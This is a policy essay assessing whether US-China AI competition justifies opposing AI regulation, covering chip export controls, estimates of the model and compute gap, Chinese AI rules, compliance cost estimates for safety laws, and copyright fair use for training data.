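Other broad goals, such as safety, can't settle the dispute either. IBM argued that open models are safer because more people can find their flaws, while Anthropic cited security as a reason to keep some weights out of foreign hands. The race argument can still be useful even though companies draw opposite conclusions from it, but it is incomplete, and companies tend to leave out the part that needs evidence.

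Each request also suits the business of the company that made it. Nvidia sells chips, Meta had released many of its models openly, and Anthropic already keeps its model weights private, so controls on weights would require little change from it. The requests may still be sincere, since a company may choose its business because of what it believes, but a legislator should look for evidence from people with no financial stake in the outcome.

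### Chip exports and the consistency test

Chip sales to China are an obvious test of whether a company keeps making the race argument when it would lose money by doing so. Less than a year after the Biden administration restricted those sales, Blumenthal asked how the government should decide what American companies may sell abroad. Dally agreed that companies should be careful about their customers, but he said that Nvidia was not the only maker of AI chips ("I wish we were") and had competitors in Asia, Europe and the United States.

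Dally argued that customers abroad who can't buy American chips will buy others, and that programmers will then write their software for those chips. Since software is most of what makes a chip useful, other customers will follow, and eventually the leading chips will come from another country. On this view, an export ban can end the United States' lead even if it slows China for a while.

This is a substantive use of the race argument, because if Dally is right, the best export policy changes. It is also consistent with his reasoning earlier in the hearing, when Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models should need a license. Dally warned that heavy regulation would drive developers abroad, but he also answered the question. He said the government should regulate uses with serious consequences, such as medical decisions, more strictly than the control of a building's temperature.

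Dally's argument is weakest on the size of the effect, because he didn't say how long customers would need to find equally good chips or how many programmers would follow them. His example also shows that he was mainly talking about market share. If Singapore made the world's leading AI chips, American companies would lose a lot of money, but China's military would be no stronger. An official who wants to keep advanced AI from China's army could therefore accept everything Dally said about software and still refuse the sale.

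Smith answered Dally at the hearing. He granted that other sellers might step in, but said a company or a country should decide how it wants others to use its technology and turn down some sales even if it loses business. He proposed something between a ban and free trade. For a country that worried Washington somewhat less than China did, the government could let Nvidia sell chips to a data center run by a trusted company, which would have to know who its customers were and forbid certain uses.

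Earlier in the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley had tested Microsoft's consistency by asking whether it would close its research centers in China. Smith replied that China brought in only 1.5 percent of Microsoft's revenue, and that an American company there is better off keeping its data in a Microsoft data center than in a Chinese one. That is a good reason to run a data center in China, but not to run the research centers Hawley had asked about.

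The dispute had changed little by May 2025, when Senator Maria Cantwell asked at another hearing how to stop buyers in other countries from passing American chips on to China. According to the summary by the Tiber Creek Group (2025), Michael Intrator, the head of the cloud computing company CoreWeave, argued, as Dally had, that other countries would fill the gap if the United States restricted its products too closely. Cantwell had asked how to enforce the controls, but this argument is about how strict they should be.

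Support for chip controls is limited evidence of consistency. Anthropic and OpenAI buy chips and compete with Chinese developers, so a ban on sales to China does them little harm and may help them. Anthropic's request for mandatory testing is better evidence, because Anthropic would have to do the tests. OpenAI also accepted some restrictions when Lehane proposed that data centers in friendly countries meet strict rules on security, staff and ownership. In the same section, though, he asked the government to remove limits on how much computing power those countries could buy, which would give OpenAI more places to build and sell.

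### American companies that use Chinese models

The consistency test also applies to American companies as customers, because they can build products on Chinese models. DeepSeek's models are freely available, and Lehane warned that building on them was risky in critical infrastructure and other sensitive work. He also suggested that security rules for data centers in friendly countries could ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy and create security risks.

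A business might still choose such a model to save money. If it runs a downloaded copy on its own servers, it doesn't have to send its customers' data to China. That addresses one of Lehane's warnings about DeepSeek, but not his warning that the Chinese government could make a developer build something harmful into the model.

An investor or developer who opposes regulation because of China but builds on Chinese models to save money would be open to a charge of inconsistency, unlike a food delivery company that picks the cheapest good model and has never argued about the race. The investor or developer could reply that a startup that saves money on its model can spend more on its product, and that the United States may gain from having more successful AI companies. That defense is about the race for adoption, and anyone who makes it should apply the same standard to regulation.

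The choice of model also bears on the dispute between Meta and Anthropic. If American companies choose Chinese models because no American open model is as good for the price, that supports Meta's claim that the United States needs strong open models of its own. It doesn't show that the government should allow the export of every American model, because Washington could encourage open models in general and still restrict a few that would be dangerous in the hands of a foreign army.

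### Where competition with China changes the answer

The race argument is most convincing when China is the source of the danger, as with export controls on chips. The United States would have no reason to keep advanced chips from China if China were not a rival, so the argument easily passes the relevance test. The companies that favor these controls are asking the government to restrict trade, not to excuse them from a duty, so the exemption problem doesn't arise. They should still give an estimate of how long the controls would hold China back, and weigh that delay against Dally's warning about lost customers.

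Protecting model weights is an even clearer case. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, but the result is a file. Dally told senators that even the largest models would fit on a large USB drive. A spy who copies that file gets what the chips produced without buying them, which is why Anthropic warned that the theft of a single model could "collapse the export control regime." That is probably too strong, because a thief still needs chips to run the model for many users, and a stolen model becomes outdated as developers release better ones. But the basic reasoning holds, and it gives companies a duty to guard their weights against spies as well as ordinary thieves.

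Who should pay for that security is still an accountability question. Anthropic asked the government to work with the companies to improve it. Public help makes sense when it provides something only the government has, such as secret intelligence about planned attacks. Competition with China doesn't explain why taxpayers should pay for security measures a company could buy itself.

The government also has good reason to check foreign models before it relies on them. Lehane proposed that federal experts look for back doors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a system, and for other signs of foreign influence. He was particularly concerned that DeepSeek has to answer to the Chinese state. That concern makes the developer's identity relevant, which it wouldn't be if the only worry were ordinary programming errors. Inspection is also a limited measure that officials can adjust according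 to what they find.

Part of Lehane's case against DeepSeek was unrelated to China: he wrote that its models were more willing than others to explain how to commit identity fraud. An American model with the same fault would be just as useful to a thief, so a rule against it should cover both. A general ban would also remove a low-priced competitor to OpenAI. If the concern is a back door in the software that runs a power plant, the government can inspect that software and keep it out of the plant without deciding which chatbot a restaurant may use.

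## The facts the argument depends on

A company that opposes a rule because of China relies on four factual claims, whichever race it has in mind. The American lead has to be small enough to lose. China has to be running the same race. Chinese companies have to be free of comparable rules, because a burden on both sides doesn't change who is ahead. And the American rule has to take up enough of companies' time or money to affect the race. If any of these claims is false, competition with China is a poor reason to reject the rule, although there may be other reasons.

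### The size of the American lead

Chinese developers are only months behind American ones. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 convinced most Americans of this. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the secrecy hardly mattered. Once o1 existed, competitors knew that the approach worked and put their effort into it, and R1 followed four months later.

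Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of ability into one index. American models have led it since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. Epoch AI also found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the gap between the two models equals seven to eight months of progress.

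Some reports make the gap look much smaller. According to Stanford University's annual AI Index, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, and Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent in October. But a legislator can't tell from a percentage how long China would need to catch up, and two models can both do very well on a test that has become too easy for them.

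The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the choice of test. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and OpenAI's 78 percent. CAISI concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report put it about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more reliable, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and a developer can't easily prepare for a private one. However, CAISI is an agency of one of the two competing countries.

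America's lead looked shakiest in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, or building the part of a website that users see. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article, cut its estimate of the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. K3 did less well in later tests. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that it solved about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which some American models came close to 90 percent. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers also found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking. In *The Latest in U.S.-China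 AI Competition*, Froman (2026) interviewed Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who estimated that China was six to eight months behind even after K3.

David Sacks treated K3 as a reason not to regulate. "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A smaller gap does make any given delay matter more. But by the White House's own account, Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it had improperly taken from American models. Lighter rules for American developers would do nothing to prevent distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers.

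American efforts to block both routes seem to be working. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses meant to keep Chinese companies from using large numbers of advanced American chips in foreign data centers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Z.AI had missed its November target for a flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

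The lead in computing power is much larger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the combined capacity of the world's AI chips at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total, or about 12 million H100-equivalents, at the end of 2025. For China, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. The five American companies therefore had about six times as much computing power as China. The ratio is rough because the estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and because Chinese developers also rent chips abroad.

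China is unlikely to close this gap soon with its own chips because it can't make enough of them. Western chips were ten times as powerful as Chinese ones in 2018, and China's best chip has since reached about a third of the power of Nvidia's B200, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that the total computing power of the chips made by Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, even on generous assumptions about the number of chips. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to be held back by a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

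The evidence therefore supports the claim that the lead over China is small in models, but not that it is small in computing power. It also suggests that chips and distillation affect the lead more than domestic rules have so far.

### Whether China is running the same race

Official Chinese policy focuses mainly on using AI. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025, aims to bring AI into industry, science, consumer products, public services and government. Its best-known targets are adoption rates for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, call for carrying out the initiative in full. The China specialists Matt Sheehan and Kyle Chan, among others, conclude that Beijing mainly wants adoption and its economic benefits. The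 U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) also describes the American and Chinese strategies as divergent.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls the Chinese strategy "fast follow". Under this strategy, China spends about ten years developing its own chips. Meanwhile, it smuggles chips, copies American advances and accepts models that are a year or two behind. It then tries to win by putting those models into factories, robots, drones and missile targeting faster than the United States does. Alexander infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because if they did, they would not accept being that far behind.

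That inference is a little too quick, because a government that believed in superintelligence but couldn't get enough chips might behave in much the same way. The five-year plan proposals also call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors and other core technologies, and in April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, said that China should attach importance to developing AGI. On the other hand, Chinese regulators told large technology companies in 2025 to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought that getting there first would be decisive, would probably have let them buy it.

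The heads of Chinese AI companies sound much more like their American counterparts. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is AGI, and Alexander names him as an exception to his own generalization. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described AGI as only a starting point and superintelligence as the final aim. Executives have reasons to talk this way, since ambitious goals attract researchers and investors. But DeepSeek and Moonshot have built models near the frontier, so there is good reason to take their stated aims seriously.

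For some purposes China's aim doesn't matter, because a developer six months behind threatens an American lead whether it wants AGI or cheaper factory software. How Chinese developers keep up matters more. If they learn largely from American releases, an American delay also slows them somewhat. Arbel and Tokson make the converse point that racing ahead pulls competitors along. The effect is limited, because a developer that catches up can do its own research. Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that some technologies don't leak. The United States has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, and the most advanced chipmaking machines have been just as hard to copy.

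Arbel and Tokson also deny that the contest has a finish line. A race to land on the moon has a clear winner, but when one country reaches some level of AI first, others will soon catch up, and customers can switch to another model when it is cheaper or better. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* also says that no government or company has a clear idea of what winning would look like. The best reply is that AI might begin to improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes permanent. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. They may be right, but they are mostly reasoning from the history of other technologies, and nobody has yet seen how far self-improvement can go.

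### China's own rules for AI companies

In some respects, China regulates generative AI more strictly than the United States does. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must prevent it from producing banned content, including calls to overthrow the state, and must uphold "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also register its algorithm with the government and pass a security assessment, whereas an American developer needs no such approval for a new chatbot.

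Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, developers must write at least 2,000 test questions covering a long list of risks, from political subversion to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse and answer at least 95 percent of a set it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything. Developers must also check samples of their training data and avoid sources in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful.

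Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels must be visible or audible to users, and others are hidden in the file's data. Chinese courts have held AI services liable in some copyright cases.

These rules constrain frontier development much less than public services. The 2023 measures exempt research and internal use, so a company can train a model of any size and use it internally without passing the assessment. The government also softened the measures before they took effect. A draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed, while the final version requires effective steps to improve accuracy. The tests mostly cover chatbots' answers to the public. China has published guidance on dangers such as the loss of human control over AI, but following it is largely voluntary.

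DeepSeek and Moonshot released R1 and K3, respectively, under these rules. That is good evidence that the rules don't keep Chinese developers from getting close to the frontier, but nobody knows whether the models would have been better without them. The restrictions that Chinese developers were complaining about in late 2026 came from Washington.

Executives are therefore wrong to say that China doesn't regulate AI, though they would be mostly right to say that Chinese law puts few limits on training powerful models. Legislators can't take China as evidence that reviewing chatbots before release destroys an AI industry, but China's example also gives them little reassurance about a law that would limit training.

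### What a domestic rule costs

There are few good estimates of what AI rules cost a frontier developer. The most explicit comes from Alexander, who supports AI safety laws and wants to show that they are cheap. He considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. All three would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test their models for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons, report serious findings, and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

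Astral Codex Ten bases its estimate of testing costs on two nonprofits that do similar work, METR and Apollo Research. Alexander guesses that their budgets are $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allows $25 million for a company like OpenAI. If training a new flagship model costs $25 billion, the low end of his range for GPT-6, the tests add 0.1 percent to that cost. People who had worked at AI companies told him that the real burden was complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure of 1 percent of training costs. He adds another 1 percent for possible later requirements, such as outside audits and ways to verify the location of chips.

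These are guesses by one writer and a few people he asked, but they are specific enough to convert into time. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of time, the lead is T × log₁₀(r), where r is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power and T is 365 to 730 days. log₁₀(r) is 1 when r is 10 and 2 when r is 100.

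If a rule takes 1 percent of the computing budget, the time lost is T × log₁₀(1/0.99), or 0.00436 × T, where T is the time a tenfold computing advantage is equivalent to. That is 1.6 days if T is one year and 3.2 days if T is two years.

The same formula gives the cost of heavier burdens:

| Burden | Time lost |
|---|---|
| A rule that takes 1 percent of the computing budget | 1.6 to 3.2 days |
| A rule that takes 10 percent | 17 to 33 days |
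| Ten rules that each take 10 percent of what is left | 5.5 to 11 months |
| A review that stops all work for 90 days | 90 days |

Alexander himself names ten rules as the point at which regulation could change the outcome of a close race. The table supports this, since the loss is about as large as the lead in models. For comparison, he cites an estimate that large chip sales to China could cut the American advantage in computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same formula, that would be a loss of between 8 and 17 months.

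The formula is only a rough guide. It equates a sixfold advantage in chips with a lead of 9 to 19 months, which is longer than most estimates of the lead in models. The sixfold figure already includes smuggled chips, but distillation, rented chips and the spread of ideas can explain much of the difference. The formula also assumes that a company pays for compliance by buying fewer chips, but a company with rich investors might raise more money instead.

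It is more misleading when a rule takes something other than money. A developer can't pay to shorten a mandatory waiting period. By the formula, a company would have to give up 25 to 43 percent of its computing power to lose 90 days. A 90-day stop therefore delays a company 28 to 56 times as long as the 1 percent rule does. Ninety days is over 40 percent of a seven-month lead, and the whole lead if it is only three months, as in the lowest estimate after K3.

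A company can keep working during a 90-day review before release. While officials test one model, the company can train the next and use the finished one internally. Each model then reaches the public three months later than it otherwise would, but the delays don't accumulate. If the company would have spent two of those months on its own testing anyway, and can do that testing during the review, the extra delay is one month. A review before internal use would be much more serious, because developers use their newest models to write code and do research. If it held up work on each successor, the company would lose another 90 days with every generation.

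Uncertainty about what a law requires can burden a company more than the requirements themselves. If a law requires "reasonable" precautions and nobody knows what a court will accept, a cautious company may hold back a model for months, while a careless one may not change anything. The cost of staff time is also hard to estimate, because the few people who understand a model well enough to test it may also be needed to improve it. A small company has fewer of them to spare than OpenAI does.

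The burden also depends on who has to comply. Alexander contrasts the safety laws with the Colorado AI Act as passed in 2024, which required schools, hospitals, employers and others that use AI for important decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, notify the people it affected and let them appeal. He expects such duties to discourage small organizations from using AI at all, which would hurt the United States in the race to adopt AI, where he thinks China is strongest. He doesn't estimate the size of this effect or weigh it against the harm to someone who loses a job or a place at school because of a faulty program. But he is right that we can learn very little about what a law costs a hospital from the fact that compliance takes a small share of a frontier developer's training budget.

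Some rules may even help the United States. SB 53 makes developers describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and Alexander argues that better security helps preserve the American lead. He also hopes that American attention to safety will strengthen the people in China who also want safety. The security benefit is more plausible, although developers can describe their precautions without improving them.

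### Which race the facts support

The four claims are most plausible together when "the race" means the race to AGI. The lead in models is short, some Chinese companies say they want AGI, and Chinese law puts few limits on their training. But the rule would still have to set American companies back a lot. The testing and disclosure laws that Alexander describes wouldn't come close to doing that, though a long halt to training or internal use would. This version of the argument also works only if a few months' lead at the right moment would last, which is the most disputed claim of all.

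China is plainly a competitor in the race for adoption, because its government has made adoption a national goal. But a lead of some months in capability matters less in this race, since a business may prefer a cheaper model. Chinese rules also apply directly to public services, so it is harder to claim that regulation burdens only American companies. The argument is strongest against a law that requires paperwork from every hospital and small business, and weak against one that applies to five or six frontier developers.

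The evidence is weakest on the military race. The hacking tests suggest an American lead in one skill that armies want, but a benchmark can't measure how well a navy uses its drones. China's rules for public chatbots hardly matter here because they weren't written for its army. An American safety law could still slow the Pentagon by delaying a model it wanted to buy. Congress could deal with that by letting the armed forces use the model during the review, without exempting the developer from the law.

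McGuire makes the strongest case for caution about regulation while the American lead is small. He wants rules soon to make advanced AI safe. But he told Froman that as long as China is close behind, rules that let it materially reduce the gap would be very hard to pass and "potentially unwise". He fears that a president could have to choose between stopping American AI systems from hacking companies and keeping the country's technological lead. He would first cut off China's access to American chips, to give the United States time to regulate.

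His argument depends on the word "materially". A rule that delays American companies by two or three days doesn't materially reduce a lead of six to eight months, so Congress could pass it without waiting for the lead to grow. A three-month delay might, and the rule's supporters would have to show that the danger it prevents justifies losing that much of the lead.

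## Copyright and payment for training data

Writers, artists and publishers say that AI companies should ask permission before training models on copyrighted work, or at least pay for it. The companies reply that this training is already lawful, and some add that the United States will lose to China if it is not allowed. As with safety laws, the strength of the argument about China depends largely on whether requiring permission or payment would shorten American developers' lead by a few days or eliminate most of it.

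### What training copies and what fair use weighs

To train a language model, a developer downloads and stores an enormous amount of text, filters out low-quality text and runs the rest through the model. The model's weights start as random numbers. The model predicts the next word, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. The developer wants the model to learn general patterns, but it sometimes memorizes whole passages.

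The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) says that several steps in developing an AI model involve copying that infringes copyright unless it is fair use. Courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose and character, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copyrighted work; how much of the work was used; and the effect on the work's market or value. The first factor favors "transformative" uses, which give the material a new purpose. The office expects the first and fourth factors to matter most in AI cases.

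Competition with a foreign country isn't one of the fair use factors. Courts sometimes consider the public benefits of a use, but in Google v. Oracle, a 2021 software case, the Supreme Court asked whether those benefits were related to the creation of new expression, which copyright is meant to encourage. A lead over China isn't that kind of benefit. The race argument therefore carries more weight in Congress, which can change the law, than in court.

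### The argument from China

The copyright part of OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House comes down to four steps:

1. Chinese developers will train on all the data they can get, whatever copyright law says.
2. American developers can't do that without fair use.
3. Access to data decides the race.
4. Training on copyrighted work should therefore count as fair use.

If the first two premises are true, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over." He also argued that strict rules would do little for the people who made the works, because Chinese developers probably have the same data already.

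Lehane also made a legal argument that doesn't depend on competition with China. He wrote that OpenAI's models learn patterns from works, and that OpenAI trains them not to reproduce those works for the public, so the works keep their commercial value. His requests were fairly modest. He wanted the government to weigh in on lawsuits where necessary, resist foreign copyright rules and give developers more government data, but he didn't ask Congress for a new exemption.

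Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) opens with a warning that America's lead is not assured, but its paragraph on copyright doesn't mention China. There, Google argued that fair use lets developers avoid unpredictable and lengthy negotiations with data owners, and that scientists need AI that can search published papers. China comes up a few paragraphs later, in a complaint about patents. AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also told the White House that limits on training data could hinder American progress.

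President Trump took up the argument on July 23, 2025, in a speech on his AI Action Plan. He said a developer couldn't be expected to pay for every article and book because it was "not doable," and "China's not doing it." Chat GPT Is Eating the World's blog post *Pres. Trump supports fair use in AI training* (2025) transcribes these remarks and his next sentence, where he said the United States was leading China "very, very substantially." If that was right, American companies could better afford to pay than OpenAI suggested. According to Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025), the remarks seem to have been unscripted, so they are poor evidence of settled policy. Trump also spoke of thousands of contract negotiations "every time we use AI," but a developer needs a training license when it builds a model, not each time someone asks the model a question.

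### Losing the data or paying for it

A developer that could not rely on fair use could still buy licenses for much of the data, but the second premise equates losing fair use with losing the data.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, and the settlement came to about 2 percent of that amount.

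The settlement resolved claims over how Anthropic got the books and kept them. Alsup had already found the training itself lawful, so the settlement isn't a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material, although *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) calls it one. A license to train on a book might cost much more or much less than $3,000. The settlement does show that a frontier developer can pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers and still attract investors.

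Scott Alexander's rule of thumb is that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, which gives a rough idea of how license fees would affect the race. If a company with $25 billion to train a flagship model had to spend $1.5 billion of it on licenses, it would lose 6 percent of its computing power and fall 10 to 20 days behind. If the licenses cost $15 billion, it would lose 60 percent and fall five to ten months behind, which could erase the whole American lead. The effect therefore depends heavily on the price, which nobody knows. A company would presumably refuse to pay $15 billion for text that added little to the model, and the owners of that text would then have to ask for less or receive nothing.

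Many copyright owners would be hard to pay at any price. *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025), by Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, makes this point better than the companies do. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Sag generously assumes that *The New York Times* publishes 50 pages a day, with 4,000 words to a page and 1.3 tokens to a word. At that rate, 1.82 million tokens a week, the newspaper would need about 158,500 years to produce that much text. Sag concludes that licensing on the scale a frontier model requires is "a fantasy."

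His calculation shows that a handful of deals with big publishers can't replace the open web, but not that a developer should get the publishers' work free. The U.S. Copyright Office's position depends roughly on whether bargaining is practical. News organizations, record companies and stock photo agencies each control a lot of valuable material and are easy to find, and some of them already sell training licenses. It is harder to bargain with the millions of people who have written a hotel review or a comment under a video, since finding one of them may cost more than the writing is worth.

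The fourth factor of fair use partly addresses this difficulty. The office says that unlicensed training harms a real market when developers can reasonably get licenses, which counts against fair use. If such a market isn't feasible, the factor may favor the developer because there is no market to harm. A court that followed this reasoning could let a company train on hotel reviews without a license but make it pay for a newspaper's archive, a possibility that Lehane's second premise leaves out.

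Penalties for past training are a more serious threat than future license fees. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comment on Request for Information* (2025), from a think tank that favors fair use, puts damages for infringement at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 500,000 books, the total would be between $375 million and $75 billion. The upper figure is nearly as much as Anthropic raised in its share sale. Some plaintiffs have also asked courts to order the destruction of models, which would delay the United States far more than a license fee would. Congress could limit damages for past training and forbid such orders without making future training free.

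Andreessen Horowitz told the Copyright Office that a licensing requirement would put smaller developers at a disadvantage, since the largest technology companies have the most money. That is probably true, although the office replied that startups also have to pay for computing power, which may cost them more, and that they could offer copyright owners a share of revenue instead of money up front. The objection matters little in the race to AGI, because the companies at the frontier can pay. It matters more in the race for adoption, where a country may benefit from having thousands of small AI businesses.

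### Chinese copyright law

Chinese developers don't have a legal right to the "unfettered access" that Lehane described. China's copyright law contains no express exception for AI training. It lists permitted uses, and since 2021 the list has ended with an open category for uses that other laws or regulations allow. The 2023 measures on generative AI prohibit companies that offer services to the public from infringing intellectual property when training their models.

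Developers of research and enterprise models in China don't have to follow the country's 2023 measures, but its copyright law still applies to them. The Foundation for American Innovation overstated this exemption when it told the White House that China had exempted these developers from copyright limits.

The best-known Chinese court cases concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found an AI service liable for producing pictures of him and awarded the Chinese license holder 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. Courts in Hangzhou then held a second platform partly responsible after its users uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train small add-on models, which produced more pictures of him. Neither case settled whether a developer may train a general-purpose model on copyrighted work. As of May 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office believed no Chinese court had yet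 considered that question.

In practice, Lehane's first premise is close to the truth. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips won't change its methods over $1,400. Sag expects that if the Communist Party saw copyright as an obstacle to AI, it would change the law almost at once, probably retroactively. American legislators shouldn't count on Chinese courts to impose the same costs on Chinese companies.

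An American ruling wouldn't fully make up for this. Copyright is territorial, so a Chinese company that copies a novel onto a server in China doesn't infringe American copyright. If its service then shows American users something too close to the novel, the copyright owner can sue in the United States. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery brought such a suit in a California federal court in September 2025 against the Shanghai company MiniMax over its video generator. But a Chinese model trained on American novels that didn't reproduce them could still compete with an American model whose developer had paid to use them.

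Congress could close some of this gap by making compliance a condition of doing business in the United States. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, it requires companies that deploy AI in the EU to follow European rules on training, wherever the training took place. Such a law would be hard to enforce against downloaded open-weight models, and it wouldn't help an American company compete for customers in Brazil. But it would at least keep Chinese companies from gaining an advantage in the American market by ignoring American authors' rights.

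### How far data decides the race

Lehane's third premise is true in the extreme case, because no company could build a good chatbot if it lost access to nearly all modern writing. Meta told the Copyright Office that a model trained only on books old enough to be out of copyright wouldn't understand modern customs and would absorb 19th-century prejudices.

Smaller losses of data would do much less damage. In OpenAI's submission, Lehane wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If the same rule held for data alone, a developer that lost a tenth of its data would lose under 5 percent of what it gains from a tenfold increase, and one that lost half would lose about 30 percent. These figures assume that all text is equally useful, but a physics textbook can teach a model more than the same number of words from an online argument. However,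 the owners of the most useful text are also the easiest to find and pay.

Chinese developers remain months behind American ones. If they already have all the same data, as Lehane thinks likely, something else explains the gap, and their shortage of chips is the obvious candidate.

### What officials and judges have done with the argument

The U.S. Copyright Office took American competitiveness seriously in its May 2025 report and reached a different conclusion from OpenAI's. It observed that the uses most important to international competitiveness, such as analysis and research, rarely produce substitutes for a novel or a song. They therefore have a good chance of being fair use, and on this view, training for them has the least need of an exemption. Companies that use vast numbers of works to produce competing works for sale, especially from illegally obtained copies, go beyond what courts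 have accepted as fair use.

That distinction is harder to apply to a frontier model than the office suggests. A developer trains the model once, and customers then use the same weights to study proteins and to write romance novels. The office says a court should also consider where the works came from and what the developer does to control the model's output, but a company still can't be sure when it begins training how a court would rule.

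The office thought the government should let the licensing market develop without intervention for now. If licensing failed for some kinds of work, it favored extended collective licensing, in which an authorized organization negotiates for all copyright owners in a field except those who opt out. It also concluded that the most effective way for the country to lead in AI was to support both its technology companies and its creative industries.

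These conclusions don't bind any court. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) reports that the office released the text a day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress and a day before the administration reportedly fired Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who led the office.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the other California decision of June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. But he expected training on copyrighted work without permission to be illegal in many cases. He called the claim that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology "ridiculous". He reasoned that companies expecting to earn billions of dollars from AI would find a way to pay for the works if they were as necessary as the companies said. Both he and Alsup ruled only on the facts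 before them (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, 2026).

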